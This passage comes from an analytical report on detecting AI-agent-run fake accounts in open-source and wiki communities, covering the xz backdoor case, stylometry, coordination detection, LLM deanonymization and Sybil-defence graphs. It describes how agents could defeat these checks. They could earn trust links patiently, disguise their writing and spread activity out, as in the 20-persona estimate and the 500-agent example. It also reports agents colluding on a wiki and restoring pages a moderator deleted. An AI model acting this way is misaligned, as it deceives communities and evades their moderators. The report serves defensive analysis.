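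Jia Tan's own work took the most effort. Somebody had to understand a specialised compression library, write acceptable patches, help Collin privately, answer users and prepare releases for more than two years. Agents can now do most of this. Kai Gritun's merged fixes show that maintainers accept such work from agents, at least for small changes. Agents can also find serious security flaws, which is more valuable to a project than contributing a file of editor settings. According to *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 such flaws in open-source libraries. A newcomer who reported several real flaws and supplied working fixes would probably earn a maintainer's gratitude quickly.

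There is less evidence that an agent could design and hide a backdoor as carefully as Jia Tan did. In AISI's test, a student recognised the agent's malicious code. But an operator could have a human expert write the backdoor, since it is needed only once, after the project has granted access. Agents could do the slow work of earning that access and respond within minutes if a testing tool reported an error.

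The 14-month wait would probably remain, but one operator could approach many projects at once. If each attempt had a 5% chance of ending in commit access, a human team making one attempt would usually fail, while an operator making 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The 5% is invented, and real attempts would not be fully independent, because a discovery in one project prompts other projects to search for the same habits. The OpenJS Foundation, for example, published its warning 17 days after Freund's message.

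## Can style and behaviour still link accounts run by AI?

Writing style is now weak evidence that two accounts share an operator, because a language model can give each account a different voice. Coordinated behaviour is harder to hide, but only if it happens often. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) planted AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data. Its best detector found every group that pushed its message four times a day but missed most of those that pushed it once a day.

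### Who wrote the text and who runs the account

Whether an AI wrote a text is a separate question from whether two accounts have the same operator. The 381 Orangemoody accounts were connected in 2015, years before chatbots could have written their edits. Today, two strangers may draft with the same chatbot and have no other connection. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, also separates detecting AI text from identifying the model that produced it, and treats text that a person and a model wrote together as a further problem. Solving all three problems would still not identify the person running an account.

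AI-text detectors can still help check quality. Wiki Education, an organisation that brings university students to Wikipedia, runs their edits through a detector called Pangram. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) explains that staff use the detector because flagged text often cites sources that don't support its claims, though they don't treat a flag as proof. Staff remove flagged text from articles and ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the student can do this, the text can go back in. The flagged share of students' work peaked in spring 2025 and later fell to just above 10%. Some of that fall could be because AI text became better disguised, since Wiki Education has no good way to estimate how much Pangram misses.

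Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how well software could separate real Telegram posts from a model's imitations of the same channels. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.96, which means it would rank a random real post and a random imitation correctly 96% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. However, the same kind of classifier scored 0.66 when both sets of posts were real but came from different months, so changes in the news explain some of the higher score. AUC also doesn't measure how many honest writers a community would wrongly accuse, which depends on its threshold for flagging.

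Even a perfect AI-text detector would flag honest editors who use a chatbot to improve their English. It would also miss a fake network whose operator pays people to write.

### Linking accounts by their writing

Authorship attribution is the attempt to identify a writer from habits that software can count, such as how often they use common words, punctuation marks and short sequences of letters. To detect sockpuppets, the software compares text from two accounts and estimates whether one person wrote both.

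In *Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, Solorio, Hasan and Mizan describe an early collection of real cases that they assembled. It has 305 confirmed cases, 105 that administrators rejected, and 213 pairs of unaccused editors who had used the same talk pages. They used talk-page comments because people write more freely there than in articles. In one case, both accounts left out the space after a full stop.

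The classifier reached an F-measure of 73%, a score that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of sockpuppets found). By the usual formula, a program that called every pair a match would score about 66% on the same collection, so the classifier was only modestly useful.

Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, collected 23,610 investigations and used edit summaries, the short notes in which editors explain a change. Each sockpuppet owner leaves little of this text, and a model trained on all owners together learns what sockpuppets have in common rather than the habits of a new suspect.

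They solved this by training a general model that adapts quickly. The software copies the general model, trains the copy briefly on one investigation, and moves the general model's parameters a fifth of the way towards the copy's. After thousands of repetitions, the general model is a good starting point for investigations it wasn't trained on.

In each test case, the software received the edits of the most active sockpuppet, along with some by uninvolved editors. It had to pick out the edits of the owner's other accounts from those of other people working on the same articles. Across 1,355 cases, its average precision was 69.4% and its recall 70.8%. Without the general model, the same design had 59.7% precision and 69.9% recall, so adding the model mainly reduced false accusations.

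Almost a quarter of the edits had no summary. Some sockpuppets wrote only the name of the section they had changed, as many honest editors do, and the software flagged both kinds of editor in such cases. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their method can't replace human investigators, though it could give them extra evidence or prompt them to open a case. They didn't test it on AI-written text.

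### Short texts, disguise and shared models

Short texts are hard to link to a writer because chance hides the writer's habits. Suppose one editor uses "that" for 2% of words and another for 3%. The average comment in the 2013 collection was 529 characters, or about 90 words, so it would contain roughly two uses by the first editor or three by the second, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. In 10,000 words, the counts would be about 200 and 300, a clear difference. Software needs less text than this because it combines many habits, but a five-word edit summary gives it very little evidence.

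Deliberate disguise was a problem before language models. Solorio and co-authors cite an experiment in which attribution became less accurate when volunteers hid their style or imitated the novelist Cormac McCarthy. A model can now disguise a writer's style in seconds. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that more than 85% of AI rewrites of 300 personal narratives were no longer closest in style to their originals, whichever model had rewritten them. In a supplementary test, software correctly matched 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 2.3% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's, the last being the rate expected from random guessing among 300 texts.

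Models are worse at imitating a particular person. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that verification methods still work when a model is prompted to impersonate an author, and *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that each model keeps a characteristic style. These findings are reassuring for a well-known maintainer worried about impostors, but they help less against a network of fake contributors, because its members only have to sound different from one another. *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy* (2025) likewise found that hiding a style tends to work better than copying one.

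If one model writes for every account in a network, its characteristic style links those accounts to each other, but also to every honest person who uses the model. If a fifth of honest contributors use the same model as a suspect account, finding that a second account uses it too makes common ownership at most about five times as likely, for example raising the chance from one in 1,000 to about one in 200. Identifying the model is also unreliable, because *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) notes that existing methods often lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text and new model versions.

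The company that hosts a model may be able to link accounts through its logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an authorised investigator place a distinctive phrase or combination of details in something an agent is about to read. The company then searches its logs from that period to find the customer whose agent read it. If two seemingly unrelated accounts were traced to the same customer, that would be much stronger evidence of a link than similar prose.

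The method needs the company's cooperation, and it doesn't cover operators who run models on their own machines. An honest editor who pasted a talk-page message into a chatbot for translation would presumably appear in the logs too, so a match shows who sent the text to the model but doesn't show that an agent runs the account.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The technical search in the election example flagged more honest people than fakes, and this problem gets worse as sockpuppets become rarer. Suppose a wiki has 40,000 editors and 400 of them (1%) are sockpuppets. A detector that finds 95% of the sockpuppets and wrongly flags 2% of the honest editors will flag 380 sockpuppets and 792 honest people, so about a third of its flags will be correct.

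For nine in ten flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. Running a second test with the same error rates on the flagged accounts would also help, because it would again flag 361 of the sockpuppets but only 16 of the honest editors. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tests react to chatbot prose, the second will flag most of the same honest editors as the first.

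Detection software can look more accurate in research than it would be in practice, because sockpuppets are so common in the test data. Sockpuppets made about 34% of the edits in Raszewski and De Kock's experiments. The reported figures imply that the software wrongly flagged roughly one in six honest edits. If it made the same errors on the 40,000 editors, it would flag about 283 sockpuppets and 6,600 honest people, so only 4% of its flags would be correct. This comparison is rough because it treats edits as if they were editors.

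Comparing every account with every other is harder still. A community of 40,000 editors has about 800 million pairs of accounts, so a test that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 800 false links.

Wikimedia's researchers took this problem into account when they designed a tool for CheckUsers. Wikimedia (2020) describes two options: a model that estimates the probability that an account is a sockpuppet, and a model that lists the editors most similar to a given account. The researchers leaned towards the list. They expected a probability score to produce many false alarms and to pick out abusive accounts in general. A list can show why two editors appear similar, and it leaves the judgement to someone with experience of real cases. It could also help honest editors find collaborators.

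The researchers also wanted to avoid exposing people who keep a second account for privacy or safety. Wikipedia advises these people not to edit the same topics from both, so a tool that compares the pages people edit should rarely link the two accounts.

Shared pages often connected known sockpuppets. In 59% of 996 sockpuppet groups active in 2020, an investigator could start from any account and reach all the others by following shared pages. In 40%, at least one account had no page in common with the rest. These figures don't show how many honest editors would also be found this way, which could be many for popular articles.

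Developers built a prototype of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Similar Editors tool* but paused its deployment in July 2023, and its task page now has the status "declined". The Foundation's newer "suggested investigations" feature also leaves the decision to CheckUsers.

### Timing, shared targets and shared aims

Coordination detectors compare many accounts, looking for ones that act at the same moments, edit or link to the same pages, or keep making the same argument. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, argue that campaigns run by AI agents can't be identified from isolated messages, because each message and account may look ordinary. Their system simulates such campaigns with up to 100,000 agents but doesn't test how well anyone could detect them.

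Antonakaki and Ioannidis did run such a test. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. They then added groups of five to 20 fake channels, which posted ten ordinary messages a day and either one or four that promoted a fictional claim. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could score each detector exactly.

| Signal | AUC when the campaign left a clear trace | AUC when it did not |
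|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 for copied posts | 0.36–0.53 for reworded posts |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 for posts within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 for posts spread over six hours |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 for reworded posts with a distinctive name | 0.74–0.80 for vaguer claims |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 at four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 at one a day |

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks. At one campaign post a day, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fakes in the hardest of these campaigns, the detector had to flag about 17% of the real channels. It wrongly flagged around 30% of channels that aggregate public reports, but 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups were small, but the pattern makes sense because honest channels that relay the same sources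 resemble a campaign.

The results were worse when a model wrote for most of the honest channels too. In a simulated version of Telegram, the detector had to flag 62 to 72 of 120 honest channels to catch 80% of the fakes. The fakes posted more ordinary messages in this version, which helped to hide them, but the main reason was that the honest channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones. Some of the flagged honest channels had picked up the campaign's claim. Wikipedia could have the same difficulty when a sockpuppet persuades a real editor, who then argues the same case.

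The 4hgoat network was quieter than any campaign in this test, with nine of its accounts averaging about one political edit per account every four days. A network seeking commit access might need its members to act together only once, when the project chooses a new maintainer. That would leave almost no evidence for detectors that rely on repetition.

A shared goal can make AI agents' behaviour detectably similar even if they never communicate. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated social network with 40 ordinary agents and ten campaign agents told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. Even when the campaign agents didn't know who their teammates were, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.62 among ordinary agents. They also shared the same posts more often. When they were told who their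 teammates were, the share of their reposts that went to fellow campaigners rose from 82% to 96%.

These differences probably overstate how easy detection would be. Half of the ordinary agents opposed the candidate, so the comparison was between a united group and a divided one. Real supporters of the candidate would have resembled the campaign more closely. The agents also were not told to hide.

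In 2026, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI models turned a small German wiki into a message board, according to investigators at the Nightingale Collective. Over six weeks, the agents posted about 18,000 times, passing on answers to research tasks while a volunteer moderator deleted their pages. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) analysed the public records to see whether timing alone would reveal the agents' coordination.

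The test counted how often different agents edited the same page within 24 hours, then shuffled the agents' names to estimate how often this would happen by chance. An error made Murtuza's first result seem to show strong coordination. The program had already discarded every pair of edits by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved different agents, and no shuffle could produce as many.

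The first timing analysis gave a false proof of coordination. The corrected test suggested the opposite, because agents followed their own edits more often than chance would predict. Yet anyone reading the messages could see that the agents were clearly cooperating. About 4,300 edits contained the language they used to pass on answers and updates, and 53 agent identities restored pages that the moderator had deleted.

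Busy pages cause another problem. Including eight of them, such as the wiki's front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513. Wikipedia's noticeboards would have a similar effect because many unconnected editors use them at the same time.

Honest people coordinate too, for example when volunteers spend a weekend improving articles on one subject. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes more generally that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. A similarity score alone can't distinguish such a group from a hidden network.

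### Language models that link pseudonyms

Language models also make it much easier to link accounts that people have kept apart. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using accounts whose owners or links they already knew. At 90% precision, their methods found up to 68% of the true matches, while the best older method found almost none. In one test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to a pool of about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum. At 99% precision, they found 45.1% of the matches, compared with 0.1% for the older method.

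These methods rely mostly on what people write about, such as their jobs and interests. In a test on film discussions, the share of accounts linked at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten. Style-based tools are also improving. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) found that its method was more accurate with larger language models.

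Such tools should work well against a person who runs several accounts by hand, because facts about that person's life tend to slip out in all of them. AI personas have invented lives, which their operator can keep separate. Lermen and colleagues filtered likely bots out of their main Reddit test, so their results don't show how well the methods would link AI-run accounts.

They estimate that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their method could find 9% of the matches with a precision of 90%. In a million accounts, that would mean nine correct links and one false one. But they tested only 5,000 accounts that had no match, far too few to measure an error rate of about one in a million. Even with no false links among those 5,000, the true rate could be as high as one in 1,700, which would mean about 600 false links for every nine correct ones.

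Linking accounts can harm privacy even if every link is correct. Some people have good reason to keep their accounts separate, and Wikipedia maintains a list of editors who have gone to prison for their edits. Running a linking tool on all of a community's members would create a record of which accounts belong to the same person, and most of the people in it would have done nothing wrong. If the record leaked, it could expose a whistleblower or help a stalker. Extending Wikipedia's ban on CheckUser "fishing" to these tools would reduce this danger.

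Even if a community limits its own use of these methods, outsiders can still use them, because public comments, unlike CheckUser data, stay online for years. In one of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, each attempt to identify a person cost between $1 and $4. They doubt that AI companies can block such use, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching. The operator of a fake network could use these methods to identify a pseudonymous maintainer and then pressure that person.

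## Can the pattern of trust between members expose fake accounts?

The pattern of trust can expose a large crowd of fakes that few real members know, but not an agent that has earned as many links as an ordinary member. Operators control what their accounts write and when, but a real member has to agree to a trust link. Researchers have built Sybil defences around that difference since the mid-2000s. These defences depend on fakes being unable to befriend many real members, and studies of social networks cast doubt on that well before language models could hold a conversation.

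### Few links between two regions

A trust graph is a map with a dot for every account and a line for every pair of members who trust each other. Fakes can link to one another as much as their operator likes. A line between a fake and a real member, called an attack edge, exists only if the operator has fooled that member.

In *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008), two linked members should know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. They confirm the link by exchanging a secret key outside the system, for example by phone. An operator who fools an honest member gets only one link to that member, called an attack edge, however many accounts the operator owns.

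A large fake network is therefore connected to the real one by relatively few links. If 100,000 fakes have 500 attack edges, cutting those edges would separate all the fakes from the real network, or 200 accounts per edge cut. Groups of honest members are rarely that isolated. Searching a large graph directly for the worst bottleneck takes too much computation, so practical methods send trust or random walks through the graph and measure how little crosses the bottleneck.

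Some features of the trust graph are easier to fake than others. In *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense*, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues consider an attacker who copies the whole honest network and sends most link requests to popular members. This leaves the spread of friend counts almost unchanged. Of the four features they compared, they found conductance the most promising. Conductance measures how many links lead out of a group relative to all the links its members have.

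### Why the calculation needs a starting point

Many familiar scores treat all members alike. Google's PageRank, for example, rates a web page by the links to it and gives more weight to links from highly rated pages. Such a measure is symmetric, which means, as Traupman explains, that relabelling the accounts leaves every reputation unchanged. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric measure can always stop members from using fake accounts to improve their rank. Loiseau gives a stronger version in a 2016 university lecture, *Network Economics*, which holds even if a member can add only one fake account.

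A symmetric measure of trust, which uses only the pattern of links between accounts, cannot distinguish a real community from an exact copy. Suppose an operator copies a community of 1,000 members, account by account and link by link. The most respected real member now has a fake twin with identical links, so the measure has to give both the same score. Sybil detectors have the same difficulty, and Viswanath and colleagues note that all of these detectors need to know at least one honest member in advance.

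An asymmetric measure starts from a chosen member and calculates how much trust reaches everyone else. The fake copy then scores zero unless some links join it to the real community. Loiseau discusses two such measures. Maximum flow treats links as pipes of limited width and scores members by how much trust could flow to them from the starting member. Adding fakes can't raise a member's own score, but the member can still overtake a rival, for example by withdrawing a link through which the rival received trust. PathRank, which uses the shortest path from the starting member, protects both scores and ranks. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) later proposed a minimal set of requirements for resisting the most profitable attacks in networks whose members do work for each other.

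The theorem doesn't settle who the starting member should be. In a software project it would probably be a founder or a few maintainers, so everyone else's standing would depend on whom those people trusted.

### Advogato's flow of trust

Advogato was a website where free-software developers certified one another. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes Advogato's measure as a flow of trust from a seed, a member the site trusts from the start.

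The calculation gives each member a capacity, which is large near the seed and smaller further away. Trust flows outwards along the certificates. Each member it reaches uses one unit and can pass on the rest, up to their capacity. The site accepts the members who receive a unit when the total flow is as large as possible.

The number of fakes that can get in depends on the capacity of the real members who certify them. A fooled member with a capacity of five keeps one unit and can pass on the other four, so that member can let in at most four fakes, however many the operator creates. Members close to the seed have more capacity, so fooling one of them does much more damage. A member with a capacity of 200 could let in 199 fakes.

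### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard lets members decide whom to accept without a central list. Each member's software makes a fixed table that pairs every incoming link with a randomly chosen outgoing one. For example, every route that arrives from Bob might leave towards Carol. Each route follows these tables from member to member, for about 2,000 steps in a network of a million people. A member accepts a newcomer if enough of the member's routes cross the newcomer's.

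Routes from two honest members usually cross, because each is long enough to visit a good sample of the network. Routes from fakes can enter the honest region only through an attack edge. Once two routes have followed the same link in the same direction, the fixed tables keep them together. They differ only in how many steps they have left, so one attack edge can carry at most about 2,000 different routes. SybilGuard accepts only one account per route, so the same limit applies to the number of fakes it accepts per attack edge.

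That cap is loose, because an operator with 500 attack edges could get as many fakes accepted as there were honest members in the million-member network. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues tightened it by replacing a few long routes with many short ones. Each member's software sends out thousands of routes of ten or so steps and records only the last link of each. A member accepts a newcomer if their lists share a link. If each list contains 10,000 links drawn at random from ten million, two lists will share ten on average, so honest members almost always match. The software also limits how many newcomers it accepts because of any one link.

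Shorter routes leave room for fewer fakes behind each attack edge. In an experiment with a million honest members, SybilLimit accepted about ten fakes per attack edge, so fakes needed nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber the honest members. In theory, the number accepted per edge is of order log n, where n is the number of honest members, so going from 1,000 members to a million only doubles it. Yu and colleagues also proved that methods of this kind can't do much better, because an operator can always add some fakes per attack edge without noticeably changing how the network behaves.

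The guarantee weakens as attack edges accumulate. A route of w steps from a randomly chosen honest member has a probability of at most gw/n of crossing an attack edge, where g is the number of attack edges and n is the number of honest members. For ten steps and a million honest members, this is at most 1% with 1,000 attack edges and 10% with 10,000. With 100,000, the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

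### SybilRank's short spread of trust

SybilRank is designed for a company that can see the whole graph. It starts by placing all the trust on a few accounts that staff know to be honest. In each round, every account divides its trust equally among its neighbours. The program stops after a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of accounts, which might be about 20 rounds for a million accounts.

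SybilRank must stop after a few rounds, when trust has spread through the well-connected honest region but little has leaked across the attack edges. If it kept going, each account's trust would eventually depend only on how many links it had, and the choice of seeds would no longer matter. After stopping, SybilRank divides each account's trust by its number of links, so that popular accounts don't rank highly just for being popular, and ranks the accounts by the result. Staff can start their inspections with the lowest-ranked accounts.

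### How well connected honest members are

All these detection methods assume that attack edges are scarce. SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SybilRank also need honest members to form one well-connected region, in which a short random walk from any member can end up almost anywhere. If honest members form separate groups with few links between them, the boundary between two groups looks like the boundary between honest members and fakes.

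Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on three large networks: Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer scientists who have written papers together. Ten to 20 steps were enough in all three. Later studies disagreed about whether social networks are usually this well connected. Yu attributes much of the disagreement to whether researchers had first removed people with fewer than five links. In some networks, this removed more than half of the members.

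Yu defends removing them because a real system could require newcomers to make five links first. Until then they would be "trial users", who could rely on an established member's judgement of others, but nobody would have to accept their votes or contributions. This is reasonable for a backup service, where trial users can still store their files. It suits an open-source project less well, because many people send one small fix and never return, and the project would ignore them under this rule.

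Software projects may also be poorly suited to this kind of detection. In their 2012 comparison of detection and tolerance, Viswanath and colleagues cite research showing that software developers form strong local groups with few links between them. The translators on a large project, for example, might know each other well but rarely deal with its core programmers. A method that started from a core programmer could then wrongly flag the whole translation team as fake.

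### An allowance of 100,000 fakes

SybilLimit allows about ten fakes per attack edge, which is a weak limit if agents can earn real members' trust. For example, an operator might run 500 agents in a community with a million honest members. Each agent spends a year answering questions and fixing small bugs, and 20 real members come to trust it. The operator then has 10,000 attack edges, so SybilLimit would allow about 100,000 fakes. The limit would not exclude any of the 500 agents, and the operator could add many thousands more accounts that had never earned a real member's trust themselves.

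Even 50 attack edges would give an allowance of 500. The allowance is an upper limit, so a method could still catch some of the agents. But in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*, Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) tested SybilGuard and SybilLimit on a network with an average of 789 attack edges and at most 1,000 added fakes. Neither method flagged many of the fakes, because there were fewer of them than the methods allow.

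There is also no bottleneck between the agents and the honest members. The 100,000 crude fakes described earlier had one attack edge for every 200 accounts, while these 500 agents have 20 each, which may be more than many honest members have. If the operator never links its agents to one another, they don't form a detectable cluster either.

Small communities are worse off. If the allowance follows the logarithm exactly, it falls only to about five per attack edge in a community of 1,000. Ten agents with 20 links each would then have an allowance of 1,000, equal to the number of honest members.

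SybilLimit also aims only to keep fakes from outnumbering honest machines, which is little help against an operator who wants commit access. To get that access, Jia Tan mainly needed the trust of one person, Lasse Collin.

### The methods find communities

In 2010, Viswanath and colleagues compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit, SybilInfer and the voting scheme SumUp to find what they have in common. Each method in effect ranks all accounts by how well they connect to a trusted member, then sets a cutoff. In a test network made of two groups of 256 accounts, all four methods ranked the trusted member's group above the other, but their rankings within each group had little in common.

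The methods therefore find the community around the trusted member, and a community-detection algorithm not designed for security performed about as well. Relying on community membership is a serious limitation, since someone outside the community may be a fake or just a stranger.

The team then attached 256 fakes to an honest network of 512 members with 40 links, and gradually rearranged the honest links until the members split into two groups. The accuracy of all four methods fell almost to the level of guessing. Across eight real networks, the methods also tended to work less well when a network was more strongly divided into groups, with a correlation of −0.81. Two networks close to this report's subject, the Advogato network and a network of votes on Wikipedia, had the second and third weakest divisions, so the methods might suit such communities better than, for example, physicists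 who write papers together. But a vote for someone on Wikipedia is much weaker evidence of trust than the phone call that SybilGuard expects.

Fakes did even better when they concentrated their links on people close to the trusted member. Viswanath and colleagues tested this in a Facebook network of graduate students, and the methods ranked fakes above real students. A system relying on those rankings would have admitted the fakes and kept out the students.

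Yu replied that an attacker can surround one honest member in this way but not everyone, because the number of attack edges is limited. SybilLimit's guarantee covers most honest members wherever the attack edges are, as long as each member makes their own judgements. The reply is sound for a peer-to-peer network, where every computer decides for itself, but it offers little reassurance to a software project, where a few publicly named maintainers decide for everyone. Yu warns that targeted attacks would succeed against a system in which everyone adopted the judgements of a few trusted members.

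### Fakes that made real friends

Evidence from social networks soon showed that fakes could get links to real users. *On the State of OSN-based Sybil Defenses*, by Koll, Li and colleagues, gathered results from earlier studies, including one of fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, and one of automated "socialbots" on Facebook. Real users accepted between 26% and 90% of the fakes' attempts to connect. On Renren, about three-quarters of the fakes' links went to real users, whereas the methods assume that fakes link mostly to each other. In some studies, fakes got real users to contact them first.

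Koll and colleagues then tested the methods with more attack edges, on an artificial network of 1,000 accounts and a Facebook network of 65,000. SybilLimit admitted virtually every fake that had one attack edge. Under SybilRank and two similar methods, fakes with one or two attack edges each outranked a large share of the honest members. The researchers placed the fakes' links at random, so these results required no strategy.

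Schemes that tolerate fake accounts also had trouble. Ostra, which limits spam, takes credit away from every link along the path of an unwanted message. Koll and colleagues point out that if a community has only a few links to the outside, spam can use up the credit on those links and stop honest members from sending messages out.

SybilRank had more success in practice. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues tried it in 2012 at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti's staff inspected after complaints from users. The ranking therefore saves staff a lot of time, but the 90% figure covers only the most suspicious accounts and doesn't show how many better-connected fakes SybilRank ranked as less suspicious.

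The results from Tuenti and those of Koll and colleagues are compatible. Many operators of low-effort fakes don't befriend real users, and SybilRank finds those accounts. When fakes have real friends, it ranks them like anyone else. Alvisi and colleagues add that the methods can also miss very crude fakes. On Renren, simple attacks defeated sophisticated methods because the fakes didn't form the large, tightly linked region that the methods look for. Alvisi and colleagues recommend catching such accounts first with simple checks on other features of the graph.

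They also recommend a more modest goal. A member could ask for a list of, say, the 200 most trustworthy accounts nearby, and make no judgement about the rest of the network. The mathematics is more reliable within honest groups, because they are usually much better connected internally than the whole network is. However, honest people left off the list get no benefit, and in an open community that group includes nearly all newcomers.

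### What it costs to buy a good rating

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an operator would have to pay to manipulate a trust score in a market where AI agents buy online services from one another, typically for one cent. The data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made between March and August 2026. The paper builds on Bazaar, a system by Post, Shah and Mislove that calculates reputation in online marketplaces as a maximum flow through past successful transactions.

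Anduin rates an unfamiliar seller from the point of view of one buyer. It looks for other buyers who have paid both the unfamiliar seller and a seller this buyer already uses. The amounts they paid limit how much trust each chain of payments can carry. An operator can create any number of fake buyers and have them pay its own seller, which costs only transaction fees because the operator keeps the money. But to connect those fakes to the real buyer, it has to spend money with sellers the real buyer trusts. Ramji and colleagues proved that an operator who spends m dollars this way can raise its seller's rating to at most m, however many identities it uses.

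They tested several rating rules on 813 buyers who had spent $41,331 in total. For each rule, they measured how often it ranked the buyer's next new seller first, and the least an operator would have to spend to get its own seller ranked first.

| Rating rule | Next seller ranked first | Cost of first place for all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place for all 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
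| Number of buyers with a seller in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Flow that combines evidence from several buyers | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The combined flow was almost as accurate as the best simple rule and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. The protection was more modest in absolute terms, since an attacker could take first place with all 813 buyers for 20% of what those buyers had spent, or with the biggest buyer alone for $291, which was 2.3% of that buyer's spending.

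The proof also leaves out the case that matters most for patient agents, in which a seller serves customers well for, say, a year and then cheats them. It assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the operator's seller, because such a payment would reflect genuine service. The theorem therefore wouldn't limit this seller, which would have earned its rating honestly.

Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a seller. This gave the most accurate ratings, with the next seller ranked first for 25.5% of buyers. They left it out of the main cost comparison because they couldn't put a price on waiting, which is little burden for a patient operator of AI agents.

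The earlier two-year budget for 20 personas ($27,720 with agents, $292,800 with people) gives a rough price for a trust link in a community of people. If each persona earned 20 links over the two years, a link would cost about $69 with agents and $732 with people. At SybilLimit's ten fakes per attack edge, each place for a fake would cost about $7 with agents. These figures depend on all of that budget's assumptions, and the 20 links per persona are also invented. The tenfold drop in price matters most because trust graphs protect a community only as long as links are expensive.

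### What still works when agents earn their links

Trust graphs still work against floods of fake accounts. An operator with one convincing agent can't turn it into a million accepted accounts, because they would all depend on the same few links. The operator has to earn trust many times over, which takes time and gives real members more chances to notice something odd. A graph would also have given no weight to Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, the accounts that pressed Collin to share control of xz, if neither had a link to anyone in the project. But they could have applied the same pressure without any weight, since they only emailed a public mailing list.

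Another defence is to be stricter about what counts as a link. A merged pull request shows that a maintainer liked a piece of code, whereas a link in SybilGuard means that one person knows another well enough to believe they aren't running fake accounts. That trust is much harder for an agent to earn through good patches. To save people effort, Yu suggested in 2011 that strong trust could be inferred from their online behaviour, such as video calls, regular chats or conversations about private matters. Agents have since made regular written chats a poor signal.

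More information about each link could help a little. Koll and colleagues suggest looking at how long links last and how often the two accounts exchange messages, though they worry about flagging too many honest people. Prost proposes rating members by the weakest of several signals, so that a fake gains nothing from being strong on one signal if it is weak on another. In simulations with synthetic data, networks of fakes and groups of colluding members lost rank when they manipulated more than a little, but honest members' ranks also matched the quality of their work less closely. An agent that does good work of every kind for two years would presumably be strong on every signal.

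Past good behaviour is a weak guarantee, because a single attack can do far more harm than all the earlier contributions did good. Yu and colleagues made this point about reputation systems in the SybilGuard paper, using the example of a machine that reliably stores other people's backups and then throws them away. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol that limits how much damage each malicious user can do, without trying to detect fakes. The limit applies to each user, so an operator with 500 accounts could do up to 500 times as much damage unless something else made accounts hard to obtain.

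The graph becomes more useful once a community has confirmed that one account is fake. Viswanath and colleagues suggested in 2010 that detection methods would improve if they started from known fakes as well as known honest members. Investigators could look at who had endorsed the fake account, whom it had endorsed, and which of those accounts had few other supporters. Most of these accounts would belong to honest people who had been fooled, so a link could only be a reason to examine their work. An operator can avoid leaving this trail by never letting its accounts support one another. It then loses the fake reviewers and extra votes that make a network worth running, but each account can still seek commit access to a different project.

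## Can vouching by members replace open entry?

Replacing open entry with vouching can keep out careless strangers. It does much less against a patient AI agent, because most vouching systems reward people for being polite and useful over time, and an agent can be both. A vouch is an existing member's statement that a newcomer can be trusted with certain actions. Its value depends on what the member checked and what they stand to lose if they are wrong.

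### How Vouch works

In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, released a system called Vouch. He wrote it for Ghostty, a terminal program (a window in which programmers type commands), which was getting two or three unsolicited AI-written pull requests a day. In *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), he argues that understanding a project used to take enough effort to filter out most unqualified people, and that AI tools have removed that filter.

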